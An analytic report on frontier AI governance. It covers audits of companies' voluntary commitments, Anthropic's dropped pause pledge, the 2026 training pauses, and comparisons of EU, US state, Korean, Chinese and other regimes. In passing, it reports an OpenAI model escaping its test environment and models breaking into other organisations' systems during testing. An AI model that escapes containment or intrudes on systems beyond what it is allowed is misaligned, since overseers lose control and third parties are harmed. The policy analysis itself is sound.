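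Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. But by late April 2024, three of them had not yet given AISI that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

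The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and Apple met four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This gap may partly reflect the commitments themselves, because a promise to protect model weights has little relevance to a company that mostly uses other developers' models.

Some of the averages are misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them had no models that generate either and got full marks automatically. The other half averaged 84%, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment.

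Companies had their lowest average score on protecting model weights, where eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The 17% figure fits the company scores better. Three companies met two of the three indicators, so if the remaining two met one each, the total is 8 out of a possible 48, or 17%.

### Grading the safety frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the safety frameworks that twelve developers published after the Seoul summit (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

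| | White House commitments | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Study | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Scoring | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 100% |
| Evidence | Anything the company had published by the end of 2024 | The framework only |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Median score | 50% | 18% |
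| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

The second set of scores is lower mainly because the standard is much higher. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and acknowledge that AI risk management is a young field. But they also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion, so much of the shortfall is not due to a lack of known methods.

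All twelve scored 10% or less on having a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Words such as "severe" and "acceptable" often had no measurable meaning, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken its promise.

The rankings depend on the method. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third. A 2026 revision of the paper notes that Anthropic's score is for a policy the company has since replaced.

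### Disclosure and conduct

Both studies are better at measuring what companies publish than what they do. A company may guard its model weights well but say nothing about it, because details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues would give its security a zero. They acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish such information.

Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its framework promised to share such results. xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, but the company left them out of the final version. Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests.

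Neither study can show whether a promise changed anything. Every company in the White House study reported its models' capabilities, but companies have a commercial reason to do that even without a promise. High scores did not prevent accidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores in both studies, and in 2026 models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during testing.

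Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly on each commitment, for example six months after making it. That would help, but outsiders would still need access to the company to verify the report. The White House Accord of September 2026 partly addresses this by calling for external auditors, though the companies choose them.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then rules, in September 2023. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to have matching safeguards in place. If it could not provide them, it would pause development and release.

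On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the company kept its existing safeguards but turned some stricter future safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Slashdot, summarising a TIME article, reported that Anthropic would now commit to delaying development only if it considered itself the leader and believed the risk of catastrophe was significant. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances.

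The new policy also added two kinds of public document. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models and explains its decisions. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as binding.

Anthropic (2026) said its thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that newer models were available by the time they ended. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that no single developer might be able to provide the strictest safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead",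 according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) also argues against rigid promises in general. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, thinks a company can seldom predict which safeguards will matter most in a few years, so it may spend its effort on the wrong ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered expensive measures or a pause.

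Critics mostly accepted that the old policy was unworkable but objected to how Anthropic had used it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it will make future agreements between developers and governments harder. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

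Anthropic's defenders point out that the policy always allowed revisions. An earlier version also let the company lower its safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent protections. Mowshowitz replies that this clause covered cases where Anthropic would add little to the existing danger, but the company may now cross a threshold first. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing.

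The critics are right that this was a broken promise in the ordinary sense, even if the written terms allowed it. Anthropic's reasons may also be sound, but that would make the case more worrying for voluntary regimes, because it would mean that competition can lead a company to break its most important safety promise even when it wants to keep it.

Williams and Freund were critical at first, but came to prefer that Anthropic openly change its policy rather than leave in place a promise it would not have kept. They still worry that other developers will weaken their own policies without adding reports like Anthropic's. They note that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

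### The pauses of 2026

Although Anthropic had dropped its pledge nine months earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had stopped general releases of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to an incident. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that smaller research projects continued.

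OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. *ChatGPT Turns 4*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that OpenAI later said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

These pauses are the best recent evidence for voluntary restraint, since both companies accepted costs that no law imposed. But each company decided when to stop and for how long. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if its security work was not far enough along by January, but nobody outside the company can make it do so. Mowshowitz had promised in the spring to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, though it is debatable whether six weeks is long enough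 to count.

### Four routes from promise to duty

Governments have used four methods to put more force behind what companies promise:

- A statute can make a published promise enforceable, as California's SB 53 does for safety frameworks.
- A code can serve as proof of compliance, as the EU's code of practice does for the AI Act.
- A government can apply pressure without a statute. The US federal review is voluntary, but OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
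- A government can put conditions in an agreement or a purchase. The memoranda of understanding that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in 2024 are an example.

California's method depends on what the company chooses to put in its framework. Stelling and colleagues say it is also legally unclear what counts as a violation. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. There may be good administrative reasons for this, but a company could use the same arrangement to put modest promises in the document that the state enforces and more ambitious ones elsewhere.

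This problem affects the European method less because the Act itself imposes the duties, even on Meta, which did not sign the code. Informal pressure is faster than either method but less predictable for companies.

A memorandum of understanding is usually closer to a promise than an enforceable contract. A purchasing contract would be stronger, since a government could require testing before it paid for a model. But this would work only on developers that want government business, and only while the government cared more about testing the model than getting it.

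### The case for voluntary commitments

Companies can act faster than legislatures. Anthropic's first policy appeared almost a year before the AI Act came into force and more than two years before SB 53 took effect. The company revised the new version three times between February and June 2026. A legislature would struggle to amend a statute that often, although a regulator with the power to write detailed rules could come closer to that pace.

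Voluntary policies also let developers work out technical details before they become compulsory. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own, and that the same ideas later informed the laws in California and New York and the EU code. At Anthropic, the policy led to better defences against people trying to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky says this required many departments with different priorities to cooperate, and he doubts it would have happened without something like the policy.

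Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how competition can spread good practice. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, but the spread of safety frameworks from one developer to twelve is consistent with it.

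Companies may also be more candid when an admission cannot lead to a fine. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed some evaluations three days late and had run others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Developers have likewise given government testers versions of their models with the safeguards switched off. Candour has limits, however, when a company also assesses its own work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways past its models' safeguards almost three months early, but Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself.

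### The case for binding rules

Binding rules can apply to companies that do not want to take part. Stelling and colleagues list six developers that agreed in Seoul to publish a safety framework but had not, including Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. Mistral has since signed the EU code, which requires it to give the AI Office a framework if it has a model with systemic risk.

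A law can also protect a cautious company from losing ground to a careless one. This is the strongest argument for binding rules, and the leading developers have made it since Anthropic's policy change. Amodei wrote that only legislation would ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News. He wants compulsory risk assessments and independent tests, and a regulator that can ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. OpenAI says it often has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

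Both companies could benefit from rules that slow down their competitors or cost smaller firms more, so their proposals need close examination, but the underlying problem is still real. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also opposes broad preemption of state laws, so he is not simply offering federal rules as a way to escape stricter state ones.

Competition can also delay or weaken laws. The EU delayed its rules for high-risk systems in 2026, and California weakened SB 53 before passing it. But a government normally has to change a law in public and by a vote, whereas Anthropic's leadership could drop the pause pledge on its own.

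A statute could settle in advance what happens when a model's test results are unclear. It would not remove the uncertainty that undermined Anthropic's thresholds, because a regulator would have the same inconclusive results. OpenAI proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. Under a law like that, an inconclusive biology test would delay the model until the developer had better evidence, which would sometimes hold back a harmless model for months. Under a voluntary policy, the developer decides what the unclear result means, and it loses money if it decides to wait.

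## How far do other countries' rules match the EU AI Act?

No other government has adopted the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models as a whole. California, New York and Illinois require similar safety documents, but from fewer companies. South Korea's law resembles the EU's in structure but has a compute threshold ten times as high and very small fines. China requires developers to assess their chatbots before launch, but the tests mostly concern content. The EU's law influenced some of these laws, though American ideas and the developers' own policies have probably influenced the state laws at least as much.

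### Two developers under six regimes

Suppose two developers each offer a general-purpose chatbot to the public in Europe, the United States, South Korea and mainland China. Developer A trained its model with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, as in the worked example in the opening section, and earned €200 million in revenue last year. Developer B used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and earned €5 billion.

| Regime | Developer A | Developer B | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
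|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Covered, systemic-risk tier | Covered, systemic-risk tier | Test the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and protect the weights | The Commission's AI Office | A: €15 million; B: €150 million |
| California | Not covered | Covered | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | B: $1 million per violation |
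| New York, from January 2027 | Not covered | Covered | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | B: $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| South Korea | Covered, generative AI rules only | Covered, possibly including the safety duties | Tell users about the AI and label its output; B must also appoint a local representative | Science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,300) for either, once the grace period ends |
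| China | Covered | Covered | Assess the chatbot's safety and file it before launch | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service, and fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) |
| US federal review | Unknown | Unknown | None, but a developer can offer early access | National Security Agency and other agencies | None under the executive order |

Only the EU treats both companies as frontier developers. Its threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and it has no revenue test. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher:

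- A: 3% of €200 million is €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million.
- B: 3% of €5 billion is €150 million, so the maximum is €150 million.

A could therefore lose 7.5% of a year's revenue, a larger share than B could. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

State penalties add up with each violation, but even at one dollar to the euro, B would need about 150 violations in California, or about 50 at New York's highest penalty, to match its maximum EU fine. That fine is more than 7,000 times the South Korean maximum, which is about 0.0004% of B's revenue.

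New York nearly had much larger penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendments cut them from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. At the original rates, six violations would have cost B more than the EU's maximum. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The Department of Financial Services still has broad power to make rules, so New York could become stricter than California again.

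If A trained its next model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would become a frontier developer in California and New York, but the states' revenue test would keep it from counting as a large one. It would therefore have only the lighter duties, which carry no civil penalty. Its EU duties would stay the same. The revenue test spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but a small company can still build a dangerous model.

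B's model exceeds South Korea's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it may not count as high-performance AI because compute is only one of the criteria. B needs a local representative because of its revenue, while A needs one only if it has enough sales or users in South Korea.

China's basic filing duty does not depend on compute or revenue. The fine is small for B, but the regulator can keep B's chatbot off the market. Nobody can tell from public information whether the American federal review would cover A or B, because its benchmark is classified. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the review could cover A and not B if A's smaller model were better at hacking. Neither would face a penalty for declining the review, though both would know that the government had used export controls against Anthropic.

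### What American and European rules have in common

CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Six were state laws or bills, two from California (including SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed) and one each from New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three were the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and disclosure rules that Anthropic had proposed to legislators.

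CSIS found four measures in all nine. The developer must:

- write a safety framework and put it into practice;
- publish the framework, with redactions if necessary;
- assess the risks of its models;
- take steps to reduce those risks.

Nearly all nine also require security measures such as protecting the model weights. Most protect whistleblowers, but New York's law and the Seoul commitments do not. Illinois and the Michigan bill require outside testing, while the final laws in California and New York leave it optional. Only SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

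The biggest difference is in how many models the rules cover. CSIS cites a May 2026 list from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute. The list had three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. By that count, about 18 models were in the EU's top tier and three were above California's threshold. The numbers are uncertain because developers often keep their compute secret, and they don't include models released since May.

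The rules also differ on which harms count. The American laws and bills focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control. The EU code adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. American definitions of catastrophe require more than 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas a single death can count as a serious incident in the EU.

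Suppose someone uses B's model to write malware that permanently wrecks a power station's control system. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $50 million. Under the EU code, B would have two days to report the incident as a disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 would probably not require a report, because the damage is far below $1 billion and B never lost control of its model.

CSIS argues that its results point to an emerging global baseline. The evidence that it is global is thin, because the nine frameworks include no Asian law or bill, and companies' promises count equally with laws. Frameworks that share the baseline can also differ in how much they require of companies. California requires a developer to describe how it handles risks and to follow its own description, whereas the EU requires developers to test the model and reduce the risks. CSIS observes that the state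 bills became narrower as they advanced, moving from substantive duties towards disclosure.

### Two broader comparisons

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil and Kenya. They recorded individual provisions, as of 30 July 2026, on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they noted whom it applied to and whether it was binding.

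Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions dealt with at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models tested. Apart from the EU, only South Korea had binding, economy-wide duties on providers to assess large-scale risks. It was also the only other jurisdiction to define general-purpose AI using a capability threshold such as training compute. Most of the rest described the technology in words, so A and B could not calculate their compute to find out whether such a definition covered them.

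How closely Japan's rules matched the EU's depends on what a researcher counts. Japan had provisions on all four subjects, but none were binding, so it would have tied with the EU in a count of subjects covered and scored zero in a count of enforceable duties.

Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their study is tilted towards the EU, because they drew their definitions partly from the AI Act. A country that controlled the same risk in a way those definitions don't cover might appear to have fewer rules than it does. But the choice of categories cannot explain why so few provisions were binding.

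The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing, instead assesses how ready 24 countries are to manage frontier risks, based on public information up to 31 August 2026. It uses 22 indicators in six groups, such as "technical safety and evaluation" and "verification and compliance". For each indicator, researchers answer yes-or-no questions and place the country in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D (lowest). The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

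| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 of 24 |
| Monitoring risks | 16 of 24 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 of 24 |
| Disclosure and records of safety commitments | 10 of 24 |
| Incident reports and sharing of near misses | 6 of 24 |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | 5 of 24 |

The World Internet Conference and Schwab and colleagues both found that governments were better at setting up institutions and writing guidance than at making developers do anything. The finding is more credible because they used different samples and methods. CSIS describes incident reporting as widely supported, but the documents it reviewed came from places that were already writing frontier AI rules.

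A country's tier on the laws and policies indicator depends partly on whether it uses its rules, which is sensible, but the tier does not measure how closely those rules resemble the AI Act or how strict they are. To reach A, a country needs at least one type of AI-specific rule and at least one investigation, regulatory meeting or decision about a particular AI product. A single rule on deepfakes and one investigation would therefore be enough, while a country with a full AI statute but no action yet against any product would get only B.

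Another problem is that a country's result can reflect laws its national legislature did not pass. EU law counts towards the results for France, Germany and Italy, and state law can count towards the result for the United States. California's SB 53 could therefore improve the American result even though Congress has passed no frontier AI law. According to the paper, failing to find evidence of an arrangement also does not prove that it doesn't exist, which matters most for countries that publish little.

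Such indices help identify gaps that many countries share. They cannot show whether a rule would stop a dangerous model, because that depends on what the rule requires and whether the authority can enforce it. The World Internet Conference sensibly gives no overall country scores and says its results are not a ranking.

### Do companies apply EU rules everywhere?

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world. It takes two main forms: de facto, where companies follow EU rules everywhere because one set of practices is cheaper than several, and de jure, where other governments copy the rules into their own laws.

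European policymakers meant the AI Act to influence other countries' rules, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* reports that lawmakers gave this influence, known as the Brussels effect, as a reason to pass the Act quickly, but Brookings predicted only a limited effect.

The Act also applies directly to foreign companies that sell in the EU (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, treats this direct reach as one of four separate Brussels effects. It is better kept separate from voluntary imitation. If B is based in California and documents its model because it sells in Europe, it is obeying the law. It shows the de facto effect only if it gives customers in other countries the same protection without being required to.

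Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views on whether companies will follow the EU's rules worldwide. Christoph argues that AI companies can easily limit their compliance to Europe, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere but give the full documentation only to European customers. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, was different because it made companies rebuild their systems for storing and processing data, and keeping a weaker system for other countries was then not worth the cost. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU code apply to the model itself. Making a separate version for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the code will tend to follow it worldwide.

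Each view fits a different part of the Act. B could write its copyright policy and training summary for Europe alone. Protecting its weights only in Europe would make little sense, because stolen weights can be used anywhere. If B trained the model to refuse requests about biological weapons, users in every country would get the same refusals unless B kept a second version. B could, however, apply filters and delay releases only in some places.

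It is much harder to show that the EU caused these practices. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found close agreement between developers' published frameworks and the code. But Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, almost two years before the code appeared. The agreement could mean that the code's drafters learned from companies, that companies prepared for the code, or both.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examined developers' privacy documents for signs of the Act's influence. Developers still used the GDPR's terminology, and only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the Act. This is weak evidence against the Brussels effect, because the Act's rules for models mainly concern subjects other than privacy, such as testing and copyright, and had applied for only a few months when the study appeared.

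Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that a de facto effect was particularly likely among large American companies with systems that the Act calls "high-risk". The EU has since delayed the main rules for those systems, so nobody can properly test the prediction yet.

Companies can also avoid EU rules by not offering their products in the EU. Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024, which is the opposite of applying European rules everywhere. Withholding products is expensive for a company that already earns a lot in Europe, so this option probably weakens the Brussels Effect most for new products with few European customers. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, notes that the GDPR's penalties were large enough to get boards' attention. A possible fine of €150 million would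 also get the attention of B's board, but the Commission has not yet fined anyone under the rules for models.

### Do governments copy the Act?

The American state laws appear to draw on American sources. Their threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 order, which CSIS says EU negotiators also used as a reference point. New York then took its revenue test from California. Neither state adopted the EU's threshold of 10^25 or its power to designate smaller models.

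CSIS concludes that the rules "evolved together" and that the EU did not simply export its own. Many of the same companies and campaign groups, and some of the same experts, took part in both California and the EU. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired the group that drafted the EU code's provisions on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford worked on the code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the report on frontier AI commissioned by California's governor. This overlap makes it hard to establish which side influenced the other, but it explains how their rules could be similar even if neither copied the other.

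The EU could still influence what companies do in California. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards and industry best practices into their frameworks. A developer could cite the EU code in that explanation. If its framework promised to follow part of the code and the developer failed to do so, it would be breaking Californian law.

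South Korea's Act is better evidence of imitation. Like the EU's, it has a separate category for powerful models, a compute threshold, powers of designation and a requirement that foreign companies have local representatives. But the threshold matches the American figure, and the fines are far smaller than the EU's. Korean legislators passed their law several months after the AI Act came into force, so they could study it, but the similarities alone do not prove that they copied it.

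In Japan, a group in the governing party wanted penalties partly because it feared that companies would answer the EU's questions and ignore Japan's. This is a subtler form of influence, since it gives Japan a reason to want enforcement powers comparable to the EU's even though it doesn't need the same rules.

CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few countries following the Act. It pointed to two AI laws in Peru that echo the European approach, and otherwise found similar frameworks only in drafts from Canada and Brazil. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Peru seems to have borrowed the Act's general approach to risky uses of AI but not its rules for models, which makes its laws less relevant to frontier AI. Schwab and colleagues found no definition of general-purpose AI in Peru, and of the four subjects they examined, they found provisions only on prohibitions.

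*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) argues that the Act's influence abroad fits "experimentalist governance" better than the Brussels effect. Under that theory, governments with similar aims try different rules and learn from one another's results. The record on frontier models fits this description well. For example, California dropped compulsory audits from SB 53, and Illinois then adopted them.

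Political changes have made copying the EU's law directly less attractive. The Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) argued that competition over AI had reversed the Brussels effect and that the EU seemed to have put its own law on hold under heavy lobbying. This was an exaggeration for AI models, because the EU did not delay the duties that cover them. But it did delay the rules for high-risk systems, which gave other governments a good reason to wait and see how the law worked. The United States also opposes foreign rules that burden its companies, which makes such rules politically harder to adopt.

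### Brazil's bill

Brazil has come closer than most countries to a law like the EU's. Its Senate passed Bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The Senate's version would regulate AI according to risk, set duties for general-purpose systems and allow fines of up to 50 million reais per violation. According to Schwab and colleagues, the bill would make providers assess large-scale risks, but it had not become law by the end of July 2026.

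Bills in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria include compulsory assessments similar to those in Brazil's bill, and they had not become law either. This supports a limited version of the Brussels effect. The European approach seems to appeal to people drafting a new law, but none of these four countries has enacted it. The bills may still pass, and Brazil's would matter most because the country's large market gives developers a strong reason to comply.

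Brazil's existing binding rules are much narrower. A 2025 resolution governs how courts use AI, and a 2026 election resolution applies to people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Neither imposes duties on the developer of the underlying model. If A and B offered their chatbots in Brazil, they would have to follow its general laws, including its data protection law, but neither resolution would require them to assess their models for large-scale risks.

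### The EEA states, Switzerland and the Council of Europe

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most of the EU's single-market law to these three non-members. The EU has marked the AI Act as relevant to the EEA, but the Act becomes part of the three countries' law only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA agreement and they take any steps needed at home. Their rules should then match the EU's almost exactly. Because the match would result from a treaty, it would be little evidence of the Act's appeal elsewhere. A Norwegian developer that sells a model in Germany already has to comply with the Act.

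Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the EEA. In February 2025, its government decided to change existing laws where necessary, mostly sector by sector, instead of adopting a general AI statute. Schwab and colleagues found that Switzerland had no legal definition of general-purpose AI and that its relevant provisions were limited to prohibitions. The European market still influences Swiss developers. The public research institutions that developed Apertus, an open Swiss model released in 2025, said they had taken the AI Act's transparency duties into account.

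The Swiss government also decided to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Schwab and colleagues describe the convention as the only binding international treaty on AI. Eleven countries outside the Council helped negotiate it. Five were Latin American, the rest were wealthy OECD members, and none were African.

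The convention has a wider geographical reach than the AI Act, but its duties fall on governments, which must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used. They must also have a way to assess and manage the risks of AI systems in general. The convention has no compute threshold or separate tier for powerful models, and does not specifically mention loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. A country could therefore ratify it without requiring A or B to test its model.
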